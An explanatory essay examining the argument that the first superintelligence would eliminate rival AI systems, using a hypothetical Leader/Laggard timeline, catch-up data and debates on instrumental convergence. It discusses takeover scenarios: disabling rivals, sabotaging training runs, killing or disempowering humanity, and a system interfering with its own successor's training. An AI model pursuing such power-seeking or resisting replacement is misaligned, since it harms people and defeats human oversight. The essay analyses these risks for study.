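# Would the first superintelligence try to stop others from being built?

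## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. People would have to build the first one, possibly with help from weaker AI. Some writers on AI risk think this would give the first system a reason to stop anyone from building another, since people who had built one could presumably build a second.

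Nate Soares is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of human extinction from AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argued that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked. He wrote that people alone might stand no chance against the first system, but the next one they built "could in principle be a problem" for it. He concluded that the first system would do better to remove the danger early.

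Soares offered this as a supporting point. His main argument was that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them because it could use the energy and matter they live on. He thought the threat of a second superintelligence was an extra reason that made the outcome overdetermined. He also told a critic that his post collected basic points and was not meant as new or deep thinking. *The Problem* (2025), a longer essay from his institute, MIRI, makes the same argument under the heading of competition for control. It argues that people could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, and that the first would probably eliminate all rivals for good if it had an easy way to do so. Rob Bensinger mainly wrote the essay and Soares reviewed it, so it hardly counts as independent support.

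Neither text sets out the steps one by one. Written out, they are these:

1. The builders of the first superintelligence were not superintelligent, so the task lies within the reach of people and the tools they had.
2. The builders, their knowledge and their chips remain after the first system exists.
3. A second superintelligence is therefore likely, unless something prevents it.
4. The second system would have other goals than the first and could obstruct it.
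5. Preventing the second system costs the first less than living with it or bargaining with it.

If all five hold, the first system has reason to prevent the second.

Some steps in the argument assume more than others. Once someone has built a superintelligence, it follows almost directly that humans are able to build one. The claim that people and chips will remain afterwards could turn out false. The clause "unless something prevents it" also covers more than the first system's own efforts. A treaty, a war, or the builders' alarm at what they had made could stop the second project, which would leave the first system with less to do.

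The fourth premise combines two conditions. A later superintelligence is a *rival* if it has both different goals from the first and the power to obstruct it. An exact copy would presumably share the first one's goals, so it would not be a rival, and neither would a system with different goals that was too weak to get in the way.

The argument depends mostly on which option would be easiest for the first superintelligence. Soares compares dismantling humanity with building infrastructure robust enough to withstand whatever humanity produces next and, in a footnote, with monitoring people closely enough to catch and shut down any attempt to build a competitor. He judges that dismantling humanity is probably easier than either. He does not consider a bargain between the two superintelligences, which might be easier than all three. He is also careful to say only that the danger exists "in principle".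 Such a danger gives some reason to act against it, but how strong a reason depends on how likely the danger is, how much damage it would do and how hard it is to prevent.

### What the terms mean

Definitions of superintelligence vary. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told the podcast Clearer Thinking in May 2026 that he did not think there was one standard definition. He defined it as a system better than any human at every cognitive task, and likely better than all humans combined. "Virtually all domains" is a weaker requirement. The difference matters for the argument because a system could meet the weaker requirement and still depend on people to keep its power stations and chip factories running.

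MIRI illustrates the minimum scale of a superintelligence with a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, but not two hundred years of experiments, because many tests can't be sped up. MIRI accepts this, though it expects a fast enough mind to find ways of needing fewer tests. Stockfish, the top chess program, beats every human player but doesn't qualify as a superintelligence because it can do nothing else.

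*Takeoff* is the period in which a system goes from roughly human-level ability to being able to act on a world scale. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) distinguishes a hard takeoff, which is swift and ruptures the course of history, from a much slower and more incremental path. A system that went from matching a competent engineer to having world-scale power over a weekend would be a case of hard takeoff. If the same change took fifteen years, other projects would have plenty of time to begin their own takeoffs.

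A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. How much is enough depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. A present-day army with its supply lines intact would have had such an advantage over the kingdoms of that time, but no army has one now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. A state that can destroy every city on Earth cannot necessarily govern the survivors or protect itself from their retaliation.

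A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. Under the definition in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), this agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton need not be oppressive or even noticeable. It could consist of many independent agents with their own aims, or of a machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise leaves the world's inhabitants alone.

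According to the argument, the first superintelligence would seek something close to the first of those powers. If it could permanently stop rivals, it would nearly be a singleton. A future is called *unipolar* if one superintelligence shapes it and *multipolar* if several do.

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Few people care about tax returns themselves, but filing one averts trouble that would get in the way of things they do care about. Some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A machine built only to calculate the digits of pi would have a use for all five. For example, it would calculate more digits if it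 survived, kept the same aim and controlled more computers.

That list does not include stopping rivals as a separate goal, so it has to follow from the goals that are listed, chiefly self-preservation and acquiring resources. Bostrom does conclude that an agent of this kind would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats "if possible". But he adds that when a superintelligence is unsure whether other powerful superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. This caveat matters here because his clearest predictions are about a system with no peers, and the first superintelligence may soon have one.

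MIRI counts an AI as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like human desires. Saying that such a system has a reason to stop rivals means only that stopping them would make that outcome more likely.

### Where the idea comes from

The parts of the argument are much older than Soares's post. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking about the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the expectation that machines would take control to a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they could think.

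The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that Gizmodo reprinted, he called the machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

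In Good's account, the first superintelligent machine takes over invention and designs the better machines that follow. Soares's argument requires people to keep inventing after the first machine exists, and to produce something it did not choose. The two are compatible, since people may well keep building machines when they no longer need to, but a very fast intelligence explosion would leave them little time to do it.

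In his note on the singleton, Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Omohundro (2008), offers an account of why a machine would want to do this. It describes tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a chess-playing robot wins no games while it is switched off, so a capable enough robot has a reason to resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. If the threat is a second machine that needs the same computers, rather than a person at the switch, the reasoning comes close to Soares's.

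### Leader and Laggard

In a hypothetical case, two companies in different countries each build a superintelligence. The first system is called Leader and the second Laggard. They have different final goals, but more computing power would help either system achieve its goal, so each stands to lose from the computing power the other takes.

Leader's and Laggard's takeoffs each last twelve months. Laggard's begins six months after Leader's, and this gap is the *lag*. Once Leader can act on a world scale, it needs two months to disable Laggard (its *attack time*) and nine months to make itself safe from Laggard (its *defence time*). All of these numbers are made up, and nobody has measured anything like an attack time for a superintelligence.

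| Month | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takeoff begins | Not yet running |
| 6 | Halfway through takeoff | Takeoff begins |
| 12 | Can act on a world scale | Halfway through takeoff |
| 14 | Earliest date by which it could disable Laggard | Still in takeoff |
| 18 | Still working on its defences, if it chose to defend | Can act on a world scale |
| 21 | Earliest date by which it could be safe from Laggard | Fully active for three months |

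Leader cannot keep Laggard from getting started, because at month 6 Leader cannot yet act on a world scale. From month 12 to month 18, Leader can act on that scale and Laggard cannot. Those six months are long enough for an attack but too short for a full defence, which takes nine. If a full defence took only three months, Leader would be safe by month 15 and would have much less to fear from Laggard's arrival.

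### Three claims that are easy to run together

Discussions of the argument often fail to distinguish three claims: that the first superintelligence would have a reason to stop rivals, that it would be able to, and that it would kill people to do so. MIRI argues separately for the motive and the ability. But its account of the motive includes killing, since it gives competition for control as one of several reasons a superintelligence would disempower humanity and wipe it out.

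If disabling Laggard took eight months instead of two, Leader would still have the same reason to do it, because it would lose just as much from Laggard's arrival, but it would lack the ability to finish before month 18. Leader could also be able to disable Laggard but have no reason to, for instance if both companies had managed to give their systems the same goals, or if a deal with Laggard were worth more to Leader than Laggard's absence.

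A system with both the reason and the ability to stop rivals would not necessarily kill anyone. Leader needs only to keep Laggard from ever becoming able to obstruct it. It might do that by corrupting Laggard's training, taking control of the chip supply, or watching every large data centre. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than watching them, though some who replied to his post dispute this. A superintelligence might also destroy humanity for its energy and matter, or as a side effect of heavy industry, without considering rivals at all. Rejecting the argument about a second superintelligence therefore does not show that the first would be safe.

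## Could people build a second one, and how soon?

A first success would show engineers elsewhere that at least one method works, and that anyone with the talent, computers and software its builders had could also build a superintelligence.

Knowing that a superintelligence is possible would not necessarily make a second one quick to build. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, with the help of stolen designs, and France took almost fifteen. Both countries knew a bomb was possible, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and train people.

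In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom remarked that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilization, and that they fill that role because they got there first. The idea is that intelligence rose slowly over evolutionary time, and civilization began soon after some species had just enough of it. Something similar may hold for AI. Chips and methods improve every year, so the first builders will probably succeed soon after it becomes possible, when they are only just capable of it. If so, later builders won't need to be cleverer than the first, because everyone's tools will be better by then.

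The remark doesn't show that they would succeed soon. If the first team barely succeeded, a slightly worse-equipped team would have failed at that date and would have to wait for better tools. No second species has started a technological civilization on Earth since humans did, but chimpanzees were never close to doing so, whereas the leading AI companies are often within months of one another.

### What a second project needs

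A second project needs chips, training data, methods, staff and, increasingly, weaker AI systems that do part of the research.

Chips are the hardest of these to get, because two projects can't use the same chip at the same time. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that one person's use of software or knowledge of algorithms leaves just as much for everyone else. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that cleverness or copying can fully make up for a tenfold gap, though it doesn't rule this out. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud.

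Methods spread through publication, gossip, staff who change employers, and outsiders who work out a competitor's methods from public hints. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors followed within months, and some of them used several times less computing power for training. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has shown that something can be done, others put much more effort into doing it.

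Copying a method takes time even when nobody hides it, and Bostrom notes that this delay alone may give the inventor a temporary monopoly. Epoch AI adds that a competitor who understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months. Staff moves don't always favour the project that is behind. Researchers leave the leading companies and take ideas with them, but researchers also join those companies, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

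Data and AI helpers can leak together through what developers loosely call distillation, in which one company asks another's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Google has complained of this, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing it to Claude. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions. A model nearly as large that was trained on R1's answers scored 62.1%, and a very small one trained the same way scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but doesn't close it.

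Distillation works only if outsiders can query the better model. A company that built a superintelligence could keep it private, and its competitors could then distill only the weaker models already on sale. Competitors might also try to steal the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers take that threat seriously. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic told investors in October 2026 it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. Theft would be the fastest route to a second superintelligence, though the thieves would have to retrain their copy before it became a rival.

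All of these resources still exist after the first superintelligence starts running. Training a model doesn't use up the chips, although the owner may want to use them to run the new system instead of training another. The engineers keep their knowledge. A war or the first system could take these resources away, but in the running example Leader cannot act on a world scale until month 12.

### How far behind the others are

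The best current evidence on how fast competitors catch up comes from models far weaker than a superintelligence. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score and calculates how many months ago the leading models had the score that the followers have now. It compares Chinese models with US ones, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes a similar comparison for hacking and other computer-security skills. The table also draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings.

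| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | About 3 months | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, computer security | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
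| Open-weight and closed models, computer security | 4 to 7 months | AISI, 2026 |
| Chinese and US models, overall | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 |

The gap between the leading US companies is probably smaller. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of November 30, 2026 that they are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Such leads can shrink quickly. In May, Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous computer-security skills. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading US models on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

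The true gaps may be larger than the table suggests. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so the followers may do worse on less public ones. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind. Good scores also don't always mean that a model is useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, recall that DeepSeek's R1 caused a stir in January 2025 although no one used it for economically valuable work. But they think the newest open-weight models can do many of the tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. The leading companies also keep their strongest models to themselves for a while, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so a competitor that has matched the best public model may still be well behind the best model in existence.

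All these figures also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, on the blog scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ a lot. If a follower is where the leader was seven months ago and progresses half as fast as the leader did, it will need fourteen months to reach the leader's present level. If copying lets it progress twice as fast as the leader did, it will need three and a half months.

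The six-month lag between Leader and Laggard concerns future systems. It is in line with the gaps in the table, but those gaps are only a rough guide to what would happen with much more powerful systems.

### AI that helps to build AI

A developer whose own AI speeds up its research might get far ahead of everyone else. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether this was happening at Anthropic. It examined internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted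 for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Lorica notes that the estimated effect ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Employees who used the strongest internal model reported being around twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. But the models were improving only about twice as fast, so something other than the employees' working speed presumably still limited the research, such as the number of chips available for experiments.

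Outsiders can't easily copy whatever is causing the speed-up. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the details would risk giving others a roadmap to go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This secrecy lengthens the wait for a second system. If the acceleration compounds, a six-month lead would also come to mean a larger difference in ability than it does today. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

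On the other hand, a project may not lose much by using slightly older AI helpers. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research on its successors, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous AI, which is only a little worse.

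The AI Futures Project has run similar calculations. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If the estimate is right, a competitor would not fall far behind merely because one of its big training runs started late. But both sets of results come from the same group's modelling, so they don't confirm each other.

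The first premise allows people the tools their predecessors had, so they would not have to build a second superintelligence by themselves. This matters because AI may be doing most of the work by the time anyone builds the first, and people might be unable to repeat that work without it. But if Leader's builders relied on a powerful helper that they never released, other companies would first have to build something like it. Judging by today's gaps, that might add several months.

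Heavy use of AI could also make the method harder to spread. McCandlish wrote that METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If that changed and a company's staff no longer understood how their newest models worked, an engineer who moved to a competitor could tell it less. The knowledge would be in the company's files and in the AI that helped with training, and competitors would have to steal those or rediscover it.

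### How long the wait might be

A second system could follow quickly if several projects are trying. Suppose that six other projects are at work when Leader's takeoff begins, and that each has a constant success rate of 0.5 a year, so that on its own it would take two years on average. If the projects succeed or fail independently, their rates add up to 3 a year, and the average wait for the first success is a third of a year, or four months.

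The chance that none of the six has succeeded after *t* years is e^(−3*t*). This is about 22% after six months, so Laggard's six-month lag is fairly long for these numbers. After a year it is about 5%. Each project has a 39% chance of success within the year, so two or three of the six would probably have succeeded by the time Leader could act on a world scale. The running example includes only one for simplicity.

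The answer depends a good deal on the assumed rates and on the assumption of independence. Each later row of the following table changes one thing about the case in the first row.

| Assumption | Average wait for a second system | Chance of none within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent projects with a rate of 0.5 each | 4 months | 5% |
| News of Leader's success doubles every rate | 2 months | Under 1% |
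| Nobody can succeed in the first three months, because a training run takes that long | 7 months | 11% |
| Leader depends on an insight that stays secret for six months, and nobody can succeed without it | 10 months | 22% |
| All six rates are 0.9 or all six are 0.1, with even odds | 11 months | 28% |
| There is only one other project | 24 months | 61% |

In the case with rates of 0.9 or 0.1, the projects' progress is correlated because they all face the same last step to superintelligence, and nobody knows whether it is easy or hard. Each project's expected rate is still 0.5, but a year without a second system is more than five times as likely as it would be if the rate were known to be 0.5. If such a year passes, the step is almost certainly hard, and the average further wait is about twenty months. A large number of projects is therefore weaker evidence that a second system will come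 soon than it seems. If they all lack the same secret insight, sixty projects will be stuck for as long as it stays secret, just as six would be.

A second superintelligence could also come sooner because the leading companies use similar methods and buy similar chips. Whatever lets Leader build the first may soon let others build one too. AlphaFold 2 and o1 suggest that a decisive insight stays exclusive to one company for months rather than years. But they are weak evidence about a company that published nothing, sold no access and knew what it had.

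More seriously, the calculation assumes a rate of 0.5, which a single success can't justify because it may have been luck. If Leader's builders and the six other projects had all been trying for ten years before one of them succeeded, that would be one success in seventy project-years. With no other information, a natural estimate for the remaining six projects would be six successes in seventy years, or an average wait of nearly twelve years for the next success. Anyone who expects a second system within months has to believe that the other projects were already close behind, or that they could find out what the winner did.

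Both beliefs currently have fairly good evidence behind them. Competitors have matched one advance after another within months, which would be strange if each advance had needed rare good luck. Even when a discovery does take luck, those who learn of it don't need to make it again. The objection is strongest if the final step depends on an odd idea that leaves few public traces, and weakest if it depends mainly on using more chips.

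### Would people want to build it?

People might also decide to stop. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, note that humanity could resolve never to build powerful AI agents that seek power. They think this depends partly on how strong the economic and military incentives are. Amodei (2026), who is among those with the strongest incentives, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

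Seeing a working superintelligence might frighten people into stopping, but it might equally convince a government without one that falling behind is too dangerous. If three of the six projects stopped, the average wait in the simplest case would rise from four months to only eight, and the chance of no second system within a year would rise from 5% to 22%. The third premise would stay false for long only if nearly every project stopped or an agreement bound them all.

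Such a halt would have to include the company that succeeded first, which is the easiest to overlook. It already has the chips, data, method, staff and AI helpers, so it doesn't need a leak. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. At that pace, Leader's developer could finish another model within a month or two, well before Laggard's takeoff begins at month 6.

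A new model of this kind would not necessarily be a rival. The developer might train it to have the same goals as Leader, if the developer knew how to do that reliably. But developers train new models partly to correct faults in the old ones, and a company that disliked something about Leader's goals would try to change it. Whether Leader would object depends on how it regards its own replacement. It might also be well placed to interfere. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. If Leader did the same work for its own developer, it would help write the software that trained its successor. To reach Laggard's training software, it would have to break into another company in another country.

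## Would the first system mind having a rival?

Here, Leader "minds" Laggard if it can expect to achieve less of its final goal with Laggard in the world than without it. Laggard can obstruct Leader from month 18 on, so whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the two systems are trying to achieve.

### What a rival could take away

Suppose Leader's goal is to prove as many mathematical theorems as it can, and Laggard's is to design as many new materials as it can. These goals don't conflict in themselves, but both systems need chips and electricity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they would be at odds if there wasn't enough energy for both projects.

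Laggard could also destroy Leader or change Leader's goals, which would be worse than competing with it. Bostrom thinks that keeping its goals may matter more to a piece of software than the survival of any particular machine, because software can copy itself. Leader would lose some time if Laggard wrecked one data centre and a backup carried on elsewhere, but if Laggard rewrote the goal in every copy, no system would be left trying to prove theorems.

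The more Leader's goal concerns the distant future, the more it stands to lose to a rival. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with mature technology could settle a large part of the reachable universe by building and launching just one self-copying probe. He adds that a system that starts late may find that competitors already hold everything within reach. Two systems with such ambitions would be dividing far more than the world's present stock of chips.

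One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense, however. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that the others accept whatever toppings one of them suggests. Each of them therefore has complete power over the order. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't give way. Leader and Laggard would be in that position unless they reached an agreement.

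### Goals that would remove the motive

Some goals, such as those with short horizons, would give Leader little reason to care about Laggard. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. If Leader's goal concerned only what happened before month 18, Laggard would become able to act on a world scale too late to make much difference. Grace also notes that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so developers may have little commercial reason to train systems that do, though training might still produce such systems by accident.

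Other goals need few resources. A Leader that wanted only to keep one city's water clean for a century would have no use for most of the world's chips and no reason to compete for them. Laggard would still threaten that goal if it wanted every resource on Earth, including the city's. So a modest goal removes Leader's whole motive to stop Laggard only if Laggard's goal is also modest or Leader can easily protect the little it needs.

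A goal can also sound more modest than it is. Bostrom considers a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the system would keep checking as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued. If Laggard threatened to take the equipment used for checking, even this system would have a slight reason to object.

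Leader's goal might be tied to a single task. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable in roughly the way a human manager would. They plan, forecast and look for advantages, but they don't try to reshape the world to raise its profits. She calls a system a pseudo-agent if it pursues a goal without taking every effective opportunity to advance it. All real agents are pseudo-agents to some degree, since none has the computing power to find the best action every time. A Leader of this sort might treat Laggard as a manager treats a new competitor, by trying to do its own job better.

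Grace thinks commercial pressure pushes in both directions, because customers want a system that can find its own way to a goal but doesn't do great damage in the process. The exemption may be least likely for the most powerful systems, because people who let an AI run a company or an army will probably want it to take a lot of initiative.

Finally, Laggard might share Leader's goal. Any chips it took would then serve that goal, so Leader would lose nothing. The match might not have to be perfect. Grace observes that people's values differ, and she thinks an AI trained on many human examples could end up within the range of human values or close to it. Two such systems might tolerate each other. But Leader would need good evidence of Laggard's goals, because a Laggard with very different goals would have a strong reason to pretend to share Leader's.

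### The argument from instrumental goals and its critics

Those who expect Leader to mind a rival argue that it would do so under most goals, and they don't claim to know which goal it would have. Bostrom builds the case on two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can assume a superintelligence will be peaceful just because it is intelligent. The second is that survival, resources and the other instrumental goals that he and Omohundro list are useful for nearly all final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

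The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the "therefore". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Things such as power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

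Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Far fewer people would try to take over the world than would rob a bank, and he thinks most would find the prospect unappealing even if they could succeed.

Thorstad criticizes the last claim, which arguments about human extinction depend on. Leader can mind a rival even if only the first claim is true, just as a shopkeeper who would never burn down the shop across the street may still wish it had not opened. Leader will act against Laggard only if some version of the second claim is also true. How strong a version depends on the action, since a Leader that would refuse to kill people might still be willing to sabotage another company's training run.

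Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will pursue what is useful to them. The best-known attempt is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a much simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room where it can choose between two other states. Suppose that it ranks the three states from best to worst and that all six rankings are equally likely. In four of the six, the best state is in the room, so the agent would enter the room two times out of three. If the room offered nine states, it would enter nine times out of ten. Shutting down closes off options, so the agent would avoid it under most ways of assigning values to the states. If Laggard disabled Leader, it would close off Leader's options too.

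Thorstad replies that an agent's values aren't assigned at random. It isn't luck, for example, that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of possible preference rankings in which he harms her, but it doesn't make him any more likely to harm her.

He also argues that the same counting can give the opposite result. Suppose the designers replace the single shut-down state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep in various ways and can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the room, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. A defender of the theorem could reply that a clever agent would see through the trick and treat all those states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor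 guide to what the agent will do.

This is a good objection to counting, but it doesn't show that Leader would be indifferent to Laggard. That depends on what goals training produces. Thorstad is fairly hopeful about those goals. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer to an ethical question and still act differently when carrying out a task, as some of the experiments below found.

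Tarsney is more sympathetic to the argument, though he also finds limits to it. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it could bring about. If one option gives an agent everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals will tend to take it. But in many pairs of options, neither includes everything the other offers. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, which gives that outcome a 25% chance.

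| What the agent values | Chance of a good result if it rules one outcome out | Chance of a good result if it makes one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good and one is terrible | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome is good and nine are worthless | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please would take the first option, while one that is hard to please would take the second. We can't tell which option gives an agent more power, in a sense that would predict its choice, without knowing something about its goals.

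Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome could achieve almost any goal about as well as possible, so its goal hardly matters here. He expects most agents of the kind he studies to find such power tempting unless they can already expect a very good result without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. He thinks the argument may be of little use for predicting behavior in a world of many powerful agents, where none has a real chance of such power.

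His exception fits Leader's situation closely. From month 12 to month 18, Leader is the only system that can act on a world scale, and Laggard's arrival would end that. The argument from instrumental goals is more plausible for the first superintelligence than for any other AI system people might build. But Tarsney assumes an agent that always maximizes the expected value of the outcome, and he leaves open whether real systems will have goals that resemble randomly chosen ones. Developers don't choose goals at random, even if they often fail to give systems the goals they intend.

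The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a more reserved conclusion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his view as being that random desires bias an agent towards certain choices, such as keeping its desires and keeping its options open, but don't guarantee them. Thorstad, drawing on the same work, adds that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with. Disempowering Laggard could close off even more, since another superintelligence might have much more to offer Leader than any human does.

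### Orders from an owner, and good intentions

Leader might also act against Laggard because somebody told it to. Companies and states wanted monopolies long before AI existed. Leader's developer would lose customers to a second superintelligence, and its government might see a foreign one as a military threat. If either gave the order, an obedient Leader would have a reason to stop Laggard even if it had no long-term goals of its own, so this explanation doesn't depend on a theory of instrumental goals.

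An owner could also forbid an attack. The company might fear a lawsuit, and its government might fear that an attack on a foreign company would start a war. Developers already try to settle in advance how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes in detail the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. But a ban, like an order to attack, works only if Leader obeys it. Otherwise, Leader's own goals determine whether it attacks.

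Leader might try to stop Laggard out of concern for people rather than a wish for monopoly, since Laggard might not share that concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses the term *pivotal act* for an action that would greatly and lastingly improve humanity's prospects. He mainly has in mind that whoever safely builds the first powerful AI would use it to keep everyone else from building one that kills everybody. His usual example is destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, though he offers it as an illustration and not as a plan. The makers of the first system might decide on such an act, or the system might decide for them.

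So even if Leader's developer succeeded in giving it humane goals, Leader might still want to stop Laggard, perhaps even more so because it would have more good to protect. But what would satisfy Leader depends on the motive. Convincing evidence that Laggard was harmless to people would reassure a benevolent Leader. It wouldn't satisfy an owner who wanted a monopoly, since safe and useful competitors take the most customers, or a Leader that wanted Laggard's chips.

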